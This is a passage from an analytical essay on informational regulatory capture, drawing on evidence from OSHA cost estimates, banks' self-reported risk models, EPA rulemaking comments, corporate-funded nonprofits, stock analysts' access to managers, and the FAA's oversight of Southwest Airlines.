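| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280 million a year (OSHA) | $83 million a year |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $24 million a year (OSHA) | slightly more than estimated |
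| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11 million a year (OSHA) | $6 million a year |

The Office of Technology Assessment gives an explanation for many of these high estimates that doesn't involve industry influence. OSHA has to convince a court that companies can comply, so it tends to assume they will use conventional equipment such as extra ventilation. It made this assumption for textile mills and foundries, although it knew of other methods. The mills then replaced old machinery to compete with foreign producers, which also reduced the dust, and most foundries switched to resins containing less formaldehyde. A high cost estimate does little harm to an agency that only needs to show that an industry can survive the rule, but it can harm workers. The study found a few cases in which closer attention to new technology might have justified a stricter limit.

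Firms may also spend less than expected because they haven't done what a rule requires. After a 1978 rule, lead smelters spent far less than OSHA had expected, largely because they gave workers respirators instead of installing the required equipment. In early 1994, lead levels in the air at most of their plants still exceeded even the old limit.

Agrell and Gautier suggest that the industry's studies became more accurate over time. The table cannot confirm this, because most of its estimates are OSHA's and four rules are too few to show a trend. OSHA's record is good evidence that cost estimates can be badly wrong when the agency knows less than the companies do, but weak evidence of soft capture, because it does not show what OSHA would have found by measuring for itself.

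### Banks that measure their own risk

Bank regulation provides a better test, because researchers can compare what a bank reported with what happened to its loans. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Banks usually want to hold less capital than regulators would like. Under the first international standard, Basel I, regulators sorted loans into a few broad categories and set a flat requirement for each, so a bank had to hold as much capital against a safe loan as against a risky one in the same category.

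Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks calculate the risk of each loan with their own models. The most important figure is the probability that the borrower will default within a year. The lower the bank's estimate, the less capital it has to hold. Supervisors approve each model before a bank can use it, but a large bank may have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters between them. The supervisors knew they were using the banks' work, as the FAA did when it delegated certification to Boeing.

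Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's records of individual loans to test these estimates. Banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. A company might therefore have loans from two banks that both estimated its probability of default, even though only one bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate. Because both banks were estimating the same probability, their estimates should not have differed systematically.

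For the same borrower in the same year, banks' estimates of the probability of default were 22 to 29 per cent lower when the estimates determined the bank's required capital. For a typical borrower, whose probability of default was 0.38 per cent, a difference of this size reduces the required capital by roughly 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. Behn and colleagues also roughly estimated that, across all the loans under the new system, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 per cent more, if regulators had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates.

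An unexpected recession, which could make honest estimates look too low, doesn't explain these results well because the gap appeared in every year up to 2012, through both a downturn and a recovery. The banks also seem to have known these loans were risky, since they charged higher interest on loans covered by their approved models than on loans covered by models still awaiting approval. Interest rates predicted defaults better than the official estimates did.

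The errors were also largest where banks had most to gain. They were larger for apparently safe borrowers, for whom a small change in the estimate greatly reduces the capital a bank must hold. Banks reported lower risks for the same borrower if they were short of capital or if lending made up more of their business. The link between required capital and actual losses was weakest under the advanced version of the system, in which banks also estimate how much they would lose in a default.

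Even so, the banks do not appear to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, which did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new system. The underestimation was worse among new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell further short of actual default rates than estimates for loans made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A loan officer who knows something worrying about a borrower may leave it out of the model, or the bank may lend more to companies whose risk its model underestimates.

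The reform also shifted lending towards the largest banks, the only ones that could afford to build approved models. They increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to banks that stayed with the standard approach. Some of that extra credit may have been useful, and Behn and colleagues do not weigh its benefits against the greater risk.

This study is useful for understanding informational capture because it comes close to showing what the regulator would have decided with better information. The estimates that did not affect capital show what banks could report when they had less reason to understate the risk. The supervisors resembled the principal in the soft capture model who trusts the company's report too much, because they set capital as if the banks' estimates were accurate when they could have discounted them.

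The study does not show that supervisors accepted the banks' figures to save themselves work, which is the regulator's motive in Agrell and Gautier's model. International rules required them to use the figures, and they withheld approval until they were satisfied with each bank's model. But even if supervisors approved every model in good faith, the capital requirements would still have been too low.

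### Do other banks do the same?

Banks also report the risk of the shares, bonds and other assets they trade. The usual measure is value-at-risk, a loss that the bank expects to exceed on, say, only one trading day in a hundred. If losses exceed it much more often than that, the bank has probably reported too little risk. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often losses exceeded value-at-risk at banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013.

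Banks had substantially more breaches in the quarter after their capital fell. In the study's first draft, Begley and colleagues estimated that a fairly large fall (one standard deviation) tripled the number of breaches. Breaches were especially common at banks with large trading businesses and when the whole financial system was under strain, which is when supervisors most need good figures.

A breach can also happen because markets suddenly become more volatile or the model is poor, and both are likely in a crisis that has also reduced the bank's capital. To separate these causes from deliberate underreporting, Begley and colleagues used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly. Their results support the view that saving capital was a motive.

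Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, avoided the problem of changing markets by studying syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk than other members of the same syndicate. This held after controlling for lasting differences between banks, so it wasn't simply that some banks are always both optimistic and short of capital. The effect was greater for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to assess. The risk estimates of banks with less capital were also less closely related to the interest that borrowers paid.

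A bank can lower its reported risk without entering false numbers, because it must choose how to simulate future prices, how many years of past data to use, and how long to assume it will hold an asset. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on these choices by hand and found that all three were associated with systematic differences in reported risk. Banks with little capital tended to choose less cautious methods. A supervisor might find each of these methods acceptable, which makes this kind of influence hard to prevent by approving models one at a time.

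These studies cover different assets and use different comparisons, but in all of them banks report less risk when they are short of capital. Honest error is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. None of the studies shows how much of the effect better supervision could have removed.

### Limiting the use of banks' models

Basel III, the next version of the standard, still lets banks use their own models but limits how much they can gain from them. In 2017 the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes these standards, agreed on an "output floor". Once it is fully in force, a bank's models cannot reduce its total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its capital requirement, below 72.5 per cent of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach gives 100, a bank whose models give 60 must use 72.5, so it gains nothing by reporting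 even less risk. A bank whose models give 85 can still gain by lowering its figure.

In a summary of their research, Behn and colleagues doubt that more complex rules will make banks safer, and they favour simpler, more transparent ones. A simple rule gives a bank fewer figures to influence, but it brings back the problem that Basel II was meant to solve. If every business loan requires the same capital, a bank that wants to earn more on its capital has a reason to choose riskier borrowers.

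## When the volume of technical material exceeds what a regulator can read

A supervisor who has to approve more than 100 risk models from one large bank may run out of time to examine them. A firm can benefit from this without hiding anything, because a weak argument is harder to spot in a thousand pages than in ten. Wagner (2010) argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that American administrative law encourages companies to send regulators too much information, a problem she calls "information capture".

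### How a duty to answer rewards long submissions

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US federal agency that wants to issue a rule usually has to publish a proposal, accept comments from anyone and consider what they send. The Act does not limit the length, number or difficulty of the comments. Appeal courts restrict the length of lawyers' briefs, and trial judges can exclude evidence that would waste time, but an agency has to take whatever arrives. The consequences, in Wagner's account, build up in five steps:

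1. A company sends long and detailed comments. It has good reason to include every objection it can think of, because courts generally won't hear an argument that nobody raised with the agency.
2. Agency staff work through the comments and answer every significant one. Even for a minor rule, the EPA typically writes more than 100 pages of answers.
3. Groups with less money drop out. They need more lawyers and engineers to follow the argument, and it has become so technical that they struggle to explain to donors why it matters.
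4. The agency now faces only one side, which can sue over any point left unanswered. In 1977 a federal appeals court rejected an FDA food-safety rule for whitefish partly because the agency had not responded to an important technical comment.
5. To get the rule finished, the agency gives way on points it has no time to contest.

Companies can win more changes by raising more objections, even when many of the objections are unsound. Suppose agency staff have 400 hours before a deadline, each objection takes 10 hours to assess, and half of all objections are sound. If companies raise 30 objections, staff can assess them all and accept the 15 sound ones. If companies raise 100, staff can assess only 40, of which they accept 20. Rejecting the other 60 unread would invite a lawsuit, so suppose staff accept them. The companies then get 80 changes, 30 of them unjustified. An environmental group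 could prevent many of the unjustified changes by pointing out the weak objections, but only if it had the resources to read them.

Wagner stresses that informational capture can occur even when officials oppose it, and that companies need not intend it. Scepticism helps less against a firm that submits more than the regulator can read than against one that withholds evidence, because a regulator can hold a company's silence against it but can hardly penalise it for a thorough answer.

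Her main example is a rule from the mid-1990s on toxic vapour from storage tanks at large petrochemical plants. The EPA required most tanks to have tightly sealed lids and an employee to look at each seal once a year, though it could have required continuous monitors or regular tests with a gas detector. A company that found a leak had 45 days to fix it and could give itself two extensions of up to 30 days. Companies kept the inspection records at the plant and did not have to send them to a regulator.

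The proposal covered tanks and other equipment and ran to more than 187 pages. Twenty-two companies and industry associations took part on the tanks alone, compared with two public interest groups and four state bodies. The EPA had to settle more than 100 disputed issues across the whole rule with a statutory deadline approaching. The final rule does not explain the lenient inspection terms or mention any objection to them. Wagner infers that the public interest groups could not keep up, and that the EPA either deferred to the companies' knowledge or conceded the point to win their agreement on others. This is plausible, but the agency may also have thought that an annual inspection was enough.

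Environmental groups often sue agencies that miss statutory deadlines, and they nearly always win. The resulting court orders leave agencies even less time to question what companies tell them.

### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) studied 90 EPA rules issued between 1994 and 2009, nearly all of those that limit toxic air pollution from major industrial sources. Law students used the agency's records to count its contacts with each kind of group. They also classified the changes the EPA said it had made in response to significant comments.

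| | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal, per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the proposal, per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of all comments | 81% | 4% |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |

The imbalance was greatest before the EPA published its proposal. Besides their informal contacts, the agency and companies exchanged an average of 86 written communications per rule about the EPA's formal requests for information. State regulators had about nine contacts per rule. The EPA took almost four years, on average, to develop a proposal, and industry had been talking with the agency for much of that time before a group that waited for publication could join the discussion.

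Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made 13 changes in response, about 83 per cent of which weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule, but more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Rules that drew more industry comments also tended to have more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56.

That correlation is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Changes that weakened rules also increased with the number of comments from public interest groups, which presumably did not ask for them. Wagner and colleagues attribute this to both sides commenting more on the same rules. But if some rules attract more comments from everyone because they are, say, long or difficult, that could also explain why the EPA changed them more.

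The classification of changes has other weaknesses. The EPA generally did not name the commenter behind a change, so the study assumes that industry asked for every change that weakened a rule. The students agreed poorly with one another on some measures and could not reliably tell large changes from small ones.

The number of contacts also cannot show that the EPA received more than it could read. The law required the agency to base its limits on the best-performing plants in each industry, so it had to talk to companies. A company may improve a rule by pointing out an unworkable requirement, even if the change makes the rule weaker. The EPA might also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted, expecting to weaken them later. Wagner and colleagues doubt this, because a court judges each objection separately and gives an agency no credit for an overall compromise.

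There is some evidence that the final rules were too weak. Environmental groups won challenges to five of the six rules on which courts reached a judgment. These groups presumably chose rules they had a good chance of overturning, so the result is weak evidence about the other 84. The imbalance was similar under Bill Clinton and George W. Bush, so it does not seem to come from having a president friendly to business. It may be unusually large in this field, however, since an earlier study of 40 rules at four agencies found that business submitted about 57 per cent of comments.

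### Comments from groups that a company has funded

A regulator with too much to read can save time by looking at who agrees with whom. A point seems more credible when a company and a charity for poor families both make it than when the company makes it alone. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) shows why this shortcut can be risky, by combining comments on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of donations by large companies' charitable foundations.

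Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of company and non-profit across years, and found that both were 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule if the company's foundation had given the non-profit money that year or the year before. The chance for an average pair was only 0.175 per cent a year, but there were many pairs, and about a tenth of the average company's comments were on rules that also drew a comment from a recent grantee. In the strictest comparison, donations made the year after a comment showed no such link, so a lasting common interest is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

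The evidence that donations changed what non-profits wrote is weaker. After a donation, the donor's and grantee's comments were more alike than was usual for that pair, but only by 6 per cent of a standard deviation, and the estimate is only marginally significant. Bertrand and colleagues also measured how negative the comments were, to check whether donors and grantees were using similar words to argue opposite positions. They found no sign of this, but also no evidence that the two became closer in tone.

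Agencies publish a discussion of the comments with each final rule. This discussion was about 16 per cent of a standard deviation more similar to a company's comment when one of the company's recent grantees had also commented. Among agencies that regularly name commenters, companies whose recent grantees had commented also received about a third more citations. Controlling for companies' spending on lobbying the agency made almost no difference. However, the discussion is separate from the legal text of the rule, and an agency may discuss an argument at length to reject it. The result is therefore better evidence that companies gained attention than that they changed the rules.

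Bertrand and colleagues consider two explanations. Non-profits may change what they say in return for money, or companies may fund groups that already agree with them. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve access to housing and credit for poor and minority families. The next year both criticised a proposed mortgage rule, partly because it would make borrowing harder for people without large down payments. The institute had its own reasons to object, and Bertrand and colleagues do not allege deception.

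A case in Florida looks more like a company buying support. The state conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 it filed comments that repeated the company's lobbying material word for word. State regulators cited the comments in a ruling that favoured the utilities, cutting their energy-efficiency goals by 90 per cent.

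Most corporate giving probably has no political purpose. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, estimated that 6.3 per cent of it may be politically motivated. When a company does donate to influence a regulator, the money goes to the non-profit and the regulator receives only the non-profit's comments, so the influence is still informational.

### Why careful reading is not enough

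Even sincere comments can mislead a regulator if a company decides which groups can afford to send them. Suppose ten charities have studied whether a proposed rule is too strict, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right. The rule is reasonable, and eight of them think so. None can afford to comment until a company that opposes the rule pays for the two that think it is too strict. Both send honest comments, but the regulator doesn't hear from the other eight.

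Each comment is four times as likely if the rule is too strict than if it is not. A regulator that began undecided and treated the two charities as a fair sample would therefore put the odds at 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, that the rule was too strict. If it had heard from all ten, it would have been almost certain that the rule was not too strict.

The two comments contain nothing false, so reading them more closely would not reveal the problem. The regulator needs to know who paid for them. Without that, it can allow for the general risk only crudely. If it knows that a quarter of charities will oppose any rule a donor dislikes, but not which ones, a single comment against the rule should make it 68 per cent sure instead of 80. That is right on average, but it gives a bought comment too much weight and an honest one too little.

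Foundations have to list their grants on tax returns, but officials would have to search for them, and a company's direct donations are even harder to trace. Requiring commenters to declare money from other interested parties would help regulators judge a comment's content and why it was submitted.

### Wagner's remedies and a reply

Wagner proposes several ways to make overloading an agency less rewarding. Courts would defer more to an agency if a balanced range of groups had taken part, and would presume against a challenger who had dominated the process. The government would appoint advocates for poorly represented interests or pay groups to take part, and participants would have to filter what they send. Wagner would also have a small team of agency experts write an early draft in isolation from companies and lawsuits, and would set powerful companies against one another to bring out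 useful information.

Learner (2011), in *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, accepts most of Wagner's diagnosis. Learner runs an environmental law organisation, the kind of group Wagner expects to struggle, but has more faith in such groups. Good advocates concentrate on a few decisive points and find allies with money. Makers of pollution-control equipment, for example, have supported stricter mercury limits for coal plants. A maker of vapour monitors might have had a similar reason to argue for a stricter storage-tank rule. This strategy depends on some business gaining from strict regulation, which will not always be true.

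Learner also objects that Wagner treats agencies too much like umpires, when their job is to protect the public. In Learner's view, agencies should manage their proceedings more firmly, as trial judges do, and train their staff to do so. Better management would probably save time, but an agency cannot exclude material as a judge can. It will have to be cautious about what it ignores as long as courts may overturn a rule because of one unanswered comment.

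The two disagree most about the isolated drafting team. Learner responds "Oh, come on", doubts that neutral experts exist, and thinks the secrecy would probably break open-government laws. Learner finds the idea of changing how courts review rules intriguing but thinks it would be slow, because judges would need a way to measure imbalance and Congress might have to act.

Paying for participation has the best practical support. Michigan and Wisconsin fund consumer and environmental groups in utility cases, and several other states have official consumer advocates. Such funding could also reduce the problem that *Hall of Mirrors* describes, because a group with public money depends less on corporate donors.

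Wagner and Learner wrote before AI models could draft or summarise technical comments. These tools could ease the overload or worsen it, because they make material quicker both to read and to produce. In the earlier example, a tool that cut the time to assess an objection from 10 hours to 2 would let the agency handle 200 objections instead of 40, but it would be overloaded again if companies used similar tools to send 500. Small groups might gain more, since they drop out because of the work of reading the material. If the record is one-sided, even an accurate summary of it will be too.

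## Softening findings to keep a firm's cooperation

An agency that has read everything a company sent may still hesitate over how to report its findings, because it will need the same company's help next year. In the models of cheap talk and soft capture, the regulator and the firm deal with each other only once. Most regulators deal with the same firms for years, so a harsh finding can lead those firms to share less information later.

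### What a harsh finding can cost

Suppose a chemical plant's managers show an inspector more than the law requires, and the inspector finds a fault. The inspector can report it at full strength or soften it, perhaps by calling a violation a "matter for improvement". Let h be the good that a full report would do. The inspector has to weigh it against three other things:

- v, the value of the managers' cooperation in each period, say a year;
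- q, how much a full report adds to the chance that they stop cooperating;
- δ, the weight the inspector gives to next year compared with this one.

If the managers stop for good, the inspector loses δv next year, δ²v the year after, and so on, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ). Softening is then the better choice for the inspector when

h < qδv/(1 − δ).

Nobody has fitted this illustrative model to data. With q = 0.2, δ = 0.9 and v = 1, the threshold is 1.8, so the inspector would soften any finding worth less than 1.8 years of cooperation, even though a full report has only a one-in-five chance of ending that cooperation.

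The threshold is this high because the inspector would lose the managers' cooperation permanently. If they withheld it for only a year, the threshold would be 0.18. It would be 0.9 for an inspector who has a second source for half of what the managers provide, and 0.2 for one who expects to change jobs soon and so has a δ of 0.5.

A regulator who cares only about the public may also be right to soften some findings. Suppose cooperation reveals one fault a year. Nine in ten faults are minor and worth 1 to correct, and one in ten is serious and worth 10. A softened finding achieves nothing, so a regulator who softens every finding gets no benefit, however long the cooperation lasts. With the same q and δ, a regulator who reports every fault in full can expect a total benefit of about 6.8 before the cooperation ends. One who softens only the minor faults can expect about 8.5, because the cooperation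 lasts longer.

Softening findings can be worthwhile, but only to preserve access for findings that the regulator will eventually report in full. Officials may also value access for reasons the public doesn't share. Friendly managers make an inspector's work easier, which makes access more valuable to the inspector but not to the people who live next to the plant.

### Why nobody has to make a threat

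The inspector's decision depends on what the inspector believes q to be, so the inspector may soften a finding even if the managers make no threats and don't intend to retaliate.

Suppose ten agencies all believe that q is 0.2, and none of them finds a fault worth more than 1.8. They soften every finding, and no firm ever withdraws its cooperation. An investigator who searches the record for retaliation will find none, just as they would if firms tolerated all criticism. The agencies can't learn from the record either, so if q is really zero, they will discover this only by publishing a harsh finding.

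A firm that has never threatened anyone would probably not meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement that capture be intentional. But if a regulator keeps softening its findings to preserve the firm's cooperation, that is still informational capture.

To detect this kind of influence, researchers need evidence other than a list of reprisals. It helps to know how accurate people's judgements turned out to be, whether those who gave a firm bad news later knew less about the firm, and what changed when private access lost its value. Researchers have all three kinds of evidence for stock analysts.

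### Stock analysts who need company managers

Analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' profits and advise investors whether to buy or sell the shares. A company's managers know more about its profits than any outsider, and until 2000 American managers could largely choose which analysts to share that information with.

Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, models analysts who accept some bias in their forecasts as the price of access to managers. With made-up numbers, the idea works like this. An analyst who gets no help from managers has a typical error of 10 cents a share, or an average squared error of 100. Each cent of deliberate optimism pleases the managers enough to reduce that figure by 6, but b cents of optimism also add an error of b². The total is

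100 − 6b + b²,

which is smallest at b = 3, where it equals 91. An analyst who cared about nothing except accuracy would therefore add three cents to every forecast.

An investor who knows that the forecast is biased upward by three cents can subtract them, which reduces the squared error further, to 82. As with cheap talk, the bias misleads only people who don't correct for it. But managers would have little reason to reward optimism if every investor corrected for it, so the bargain probably depends on some investors not doing so.

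Lim found that individual analysts' forecasts were consistent with the model. In *Analysts' Rationality and Forecast Bias*, Mest and Plummer (2003) used it to predict that analysts should be less biased about figures that matter less to managers. Someone auditing a regulator could similarly check whether its findings are mildest on the subjects a firm cares about most.

Managers may want something more specific than optimism. Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, studied annual forecasts by 7,871 analysts between 1983 and mid-2000. Companies usually let executives sell their own shares only after announcing profits. Executives who plan to sell therefore benefit from high forecasts early in the year, which support the share price, and from a final forecast low enough for the company to beat.

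Analysts whose first forecast was too high and whose last was at or below the true figure made more accurate final forecasts than their rivals, by about 6.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100 that ranks analysts covering the same company. They were also less likely to lose their jobs. Ke and Yu inferred a job loss when an analyst moved to a small brokerage or disappeared from the database, as about 15 per cent did in an average year. A one-standard-deviation increase in how often an analyst followed the forecasting pattern lowered the chance of job loss by about 1 percentage point. The link between the pattern and accuracy was stronger at companies whose executives were selling shares heavily.

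Analysts who stayed optimistic all year were less accurate, and their jobs were no safer. This is some evidence against the simple version of Lim's argument, but not against the broader idea that analysts bias their forecasts in exchange for access.

Ke and Yu could not observe conversations with managers, and a diligent analyst who kept revising an overly optimistic first forecast might produce the same pattern without flattering anyone. They did find that analysts who followed the pattern one year made more accurate annual forecasts the next, even after controlling for their accuracy in the first year. The evidence for quarterly forecasts was weaker. The main results also held at brokerages with no investment banking business, so wanting to win banking fees from the companies cannot fully explain them.

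A more direct test compares analysts who downgrade a company with those who upgrade it. If managers talk less to analysts who have downgraded the company, those analysts' later forecasts should be less accurate by comparison. Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, measured each analyst's accuracy relative to other analysts before and after a change of recommendation. In roughly 20,000 recommendations from 1993 to 2002, analysts who downgraded a company gained significantly less in relative accuracy than those who upgraded it.

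Managers can quietly punish analysts for unfavorable reports in many ways. Matsumoto lists some in the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006): keeping an analyst out of meetings, not returning calls, cancelling appointments, and refusing to answer the analyst's questions during conference calls. Matsumoto adds that analysts who expect to lose information after a negative report may be less inclined to write one. Reports that were never written can't appear in the data, so the study probably captures only part of managers' influence.

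### What happened when private disclosure ended

In October 2000 a new American rule, Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD), took away much of what managers had to offer. A company that intentionally gives important unpublished information to market professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, has to give it to the public at the same time. If the company discloses the information unintentionally, it has to publish it promptly.

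In *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, argued that analysts might slant their reports to secure "continued access" to private information. It pointed to accounts of companies that shut critical analysts out of calls and meetings. The SEC was mainly worried, however, about fairness to ordinary investors.

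Chen and Matsumoto found the gap between upgrading and downgrading analysts before the rule but not after it. This weakens the explanation that optimistic analysts work harder or know their companies better, since the rule would not have changed that. But their data cover only about 20 months under the rule, which may be too short to reveal a smaller gap.

Managers still have some control over access because they decide who may ask a question on a conference call. A well-chosen question can be valuable even though everyone hears the answer, because the analyst who asks can combine it with what he or she already knows. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, used transcripts from after the rule and found that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to get to ask a question. Analysts who downgraded a company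 got fewer chances, but only if they lacked prestige. Managers apparently find it harder to ignore a critic whom investors respect, and they may also find it harder to ignore a regulator with a strong reputation.

*Playing Favorites* finds that companies that call disproportionately on bullish analysts tend to perform worse afterwards, which suggests that some managers choose friendly questioners when they have bad news to hide.

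Private contact also remained useful to analysts. *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (Markov, Subasi and colleagues, 2014) found that brokerages that host investor conferences for a company issue more accurate and timely forecasts than those that don't. *Inside the black box of analyst decision making* (IR Impact, 2014) describes a survey of more than 700 analysts, which found that private conversations with managers still mattered to their forecasts and recommendations. This may be because the rule lets managers share details that are unimportant on their own but complete an analyst's picture of the company.

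Opponents of Regulation FD had warned that companies would respond by disclosing less to everyone. The SEC narrowed the rule to reduce this risk, but it still seems to have hurt small companies. *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital* (Gomes, Gorton and Madureira, 2004) found that the rule shifted the work of producing information away from small companies and raised their cost of capital. Private access had given analysts a reason to study these companies, though it had also given them a reason to write about them favorably.

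### How analysts differ from regulators

An analyst has no legal power over a company, while a bank supervisor can demand a bank's records and an aviation inspector can ground an airline's planes. For a regulator, v covers only what a firm provides beyond what the law can compel, so it should usually be smaller than for an analyst. A government tester who needs a developer's consent to examine an AI model is closer to an analyst in this respect.

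Analysts also compete with each other, so a manager can stop talking to one and still talk to twenty others. An analyst who falls behind rivals may lose pay or a job. Analysts therefore gain personally from access in a way that most regulators don't. A firm that quarrels with its regulator usually can't switch to another, although it may be able to get a troublesome inspector replaced.

Regulators may be more vulnerable than analysts in another way. A company reports its profits every quarter, so an analyst whose forecasts were too favorable is shown to be wrong within months. A softened inspection report may have no visible consequences for years, and if the plant never has an accident, nobody will go back to check it. Regulation FD offers no direct evidence about regulators, because the SEC excluded companies' communications with government agencies from the rule.

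### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks. After the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, invited David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what had happened at the New York Fed. Beim's team interviewed its supervisors and reported in 2009.

CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) reports that many supervisors were found to be reluctant to press the banks to change. Some interviewees blamed "excessive deference" on the relationship managers, who handled dealings with individual banks, and on their lack of seniority, training, experience and confidence. One supervisor recalled, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the [regulatory] capture set in."

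These passages are stronger evidence that supervisors deferred to banks than of why they did. An inexperienced supervisor might give way to a confident banker even without needing any information from the bank. But inexperience also makes a supervisor more dependent on the bank's explanations, and so more anxious to stay on good terms with its staff. The interviews alone are not enough to separate these causes. People looking back on a financial disaster also have reason to remember their colleagues as timid.

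Three weeks is also too short to learn how a bank reacts to criticism. If the recollection is accurate, new supervisors were probably copying their colleagues. An office could keep softening its findings long after everyone there had forgotten which bank they had feared offending.

Dudley did at least commission the criticism, but it is unclear how much the New York Fed changed. In a U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 113-570*) six years after the crisis, one senator cited troubling reports from former employees and suggested that it was "back to business as usual".

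### Southwest's missed inspections

The official record is much fuller for Southwest Airlines, which Reiss contrasts with the FAA's success in collecting safety reports. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA responded with a directive requiring airlines to check older 737s for cracks, eventually every 4,500 flights.

On March 14, 2007, Southwest discovered that it had missed these checks on dozens of planes. It later put the number at 46. The planes had flown in violation of the directive for up to nine months, making more than 60,000 flights. The airline told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector the next day. Under FAA rules, Southwest had to stop flying the planes immediately, and the inspector had to make sure it did.

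The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership* (2008) describes what the inspector did instead. He encouraged Southwest to report the violation through a voluntary disclosure programme, which would spare it a fine. He accepted the airline's statement that the violation had ended, although he knew the planes were still flying. They made another 1,451 flights, carrying about 145,000 passengers. When Southwest finally checked the planes, it found cracks in five of them.

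The inspector general's office concluded that the FAA's local office had developed an "overly collaborative relationship" with Southwest. People inside the FAA had been warning about this for some time, as Calvin Scovel, the inspector general, told Congress in *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (2008). In 2005 the manager of the local office complained that the maintenance inspector had let Southwest submit a violation as a voluntary disclosure after an FAA inspector had already found it. A review that December identified five cases that called for enforcement but that the maintenance inspector had handled with a mild letter. Scovel found no evidence that the FAA acted on the review.

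Southwest's repeated disclosures should also have caused concern. It violated four directives a total of eight times between December 2006 and March 2008, and the FAA accepted five of the eight violations into the programme. The programme requires airlines to propose a comprehensive fix. For the missed crack checks, Southwest counselled its staff on reading directives properly and planned to hire one more person. The FAA accepted this, and Southwest later missed the same checks on more planes.

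This is only partly a case of softening findings to keep information flowing. The maintenance inspector later admitted that he should have grounded the planes, and explained that he thought doing so "would have negative consequences for the FAA". He was apparently worried about embarrassment or politics, and did not mention losing Southwest's data. He also had a personal connection to the airline, which points to the revolving door instead. An inspector who had reported to him left the FAA and two weeks later became the Southwest manager in charge of both compliance with directives and voluntary disclosures.

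The FAA's reliance on Southwest's word still made the failure worse. FAA inspectors had not examined the airline's system for complying with directives since 1999, and 21 important inspections were overdue. The local FAA office did not get the identification numbers of the affected planes until eight months after the disclosure. Until then, it could not have known whether Southwest had reported every affected plane or whether they had all since passed their checks.

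Inspectors who pressed airlines harder sometimes lost access to them. One of the two whistleblowers in the Southwest case spent five months away from his oversight duties while the FAA investigated an anonymous complaint that nobody substantiated. The office manager said the maintenance inspector had indicated that the complaint came from a Southwest representative. At Northwest Airlines, FAA managers moved an experienced inspector to a desk job after the airline complained about him. In these cases the agency itself penalized individual inspectors for harsh findings, and their colleagues could infer the risk without an explicit warning.

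ENN's *Watchdog says FAA, Southwest ties too close* reported that Southwest replied that it operated safely, and that the FAA called the problem an isolated incident. The inspector general's office answered that the FAA could not be sure the problem was isolated, because the weaknesses in its controls were nationwide. A 2005 audit had found that inspectors missed 26 per cent of their planned inspections at five large airlines, and that more than half of the missed inspections were in areas where they had already identified risks.

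### When leniency brings in safety data

Even so, Scovel did not recommend ending voluntary disclosure. He told Congress that the programmes could reveal problems that might otherwise stay hidden, and that he did not want the FAA to go back to relying mainly on fines.

The case for leniency is strongest when only the person who made a mistake knows about it. A pilot who misreads an instruction and corrects the error in time has no reason to tell an agency that will punish the admission. The Aviation Safety Action Program lets pilots, mechanics and other employees report such events without fear of enforcement or discipline. The disclosure programme that Southwest used is similar but covers airlines, which get a letter of correction instead of a fine. The FAA gives up penalties under both programmes, but it could seldom have imposed them because it would not have known about most of the violations.

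The value of this exchange depends on how many of the reported violations airlines correct. Suppose inspectors working alone would find 10 of every 100 violations and get all 10 corrected. Now suppose a promise of leniency persuades airlines to report 80, and inspectors find 2 of the other 20 and get both corrected. If the airlines correct everything they report, the agency gets 82 corrections instead of 10. If they correct only one in ten, it gets 8 from the reports and 2 from its inspectors, so it has given up the penalties without gaining any corrections. It may even be worse off, because airlines that never pay a fine have less reason to prevent violations.

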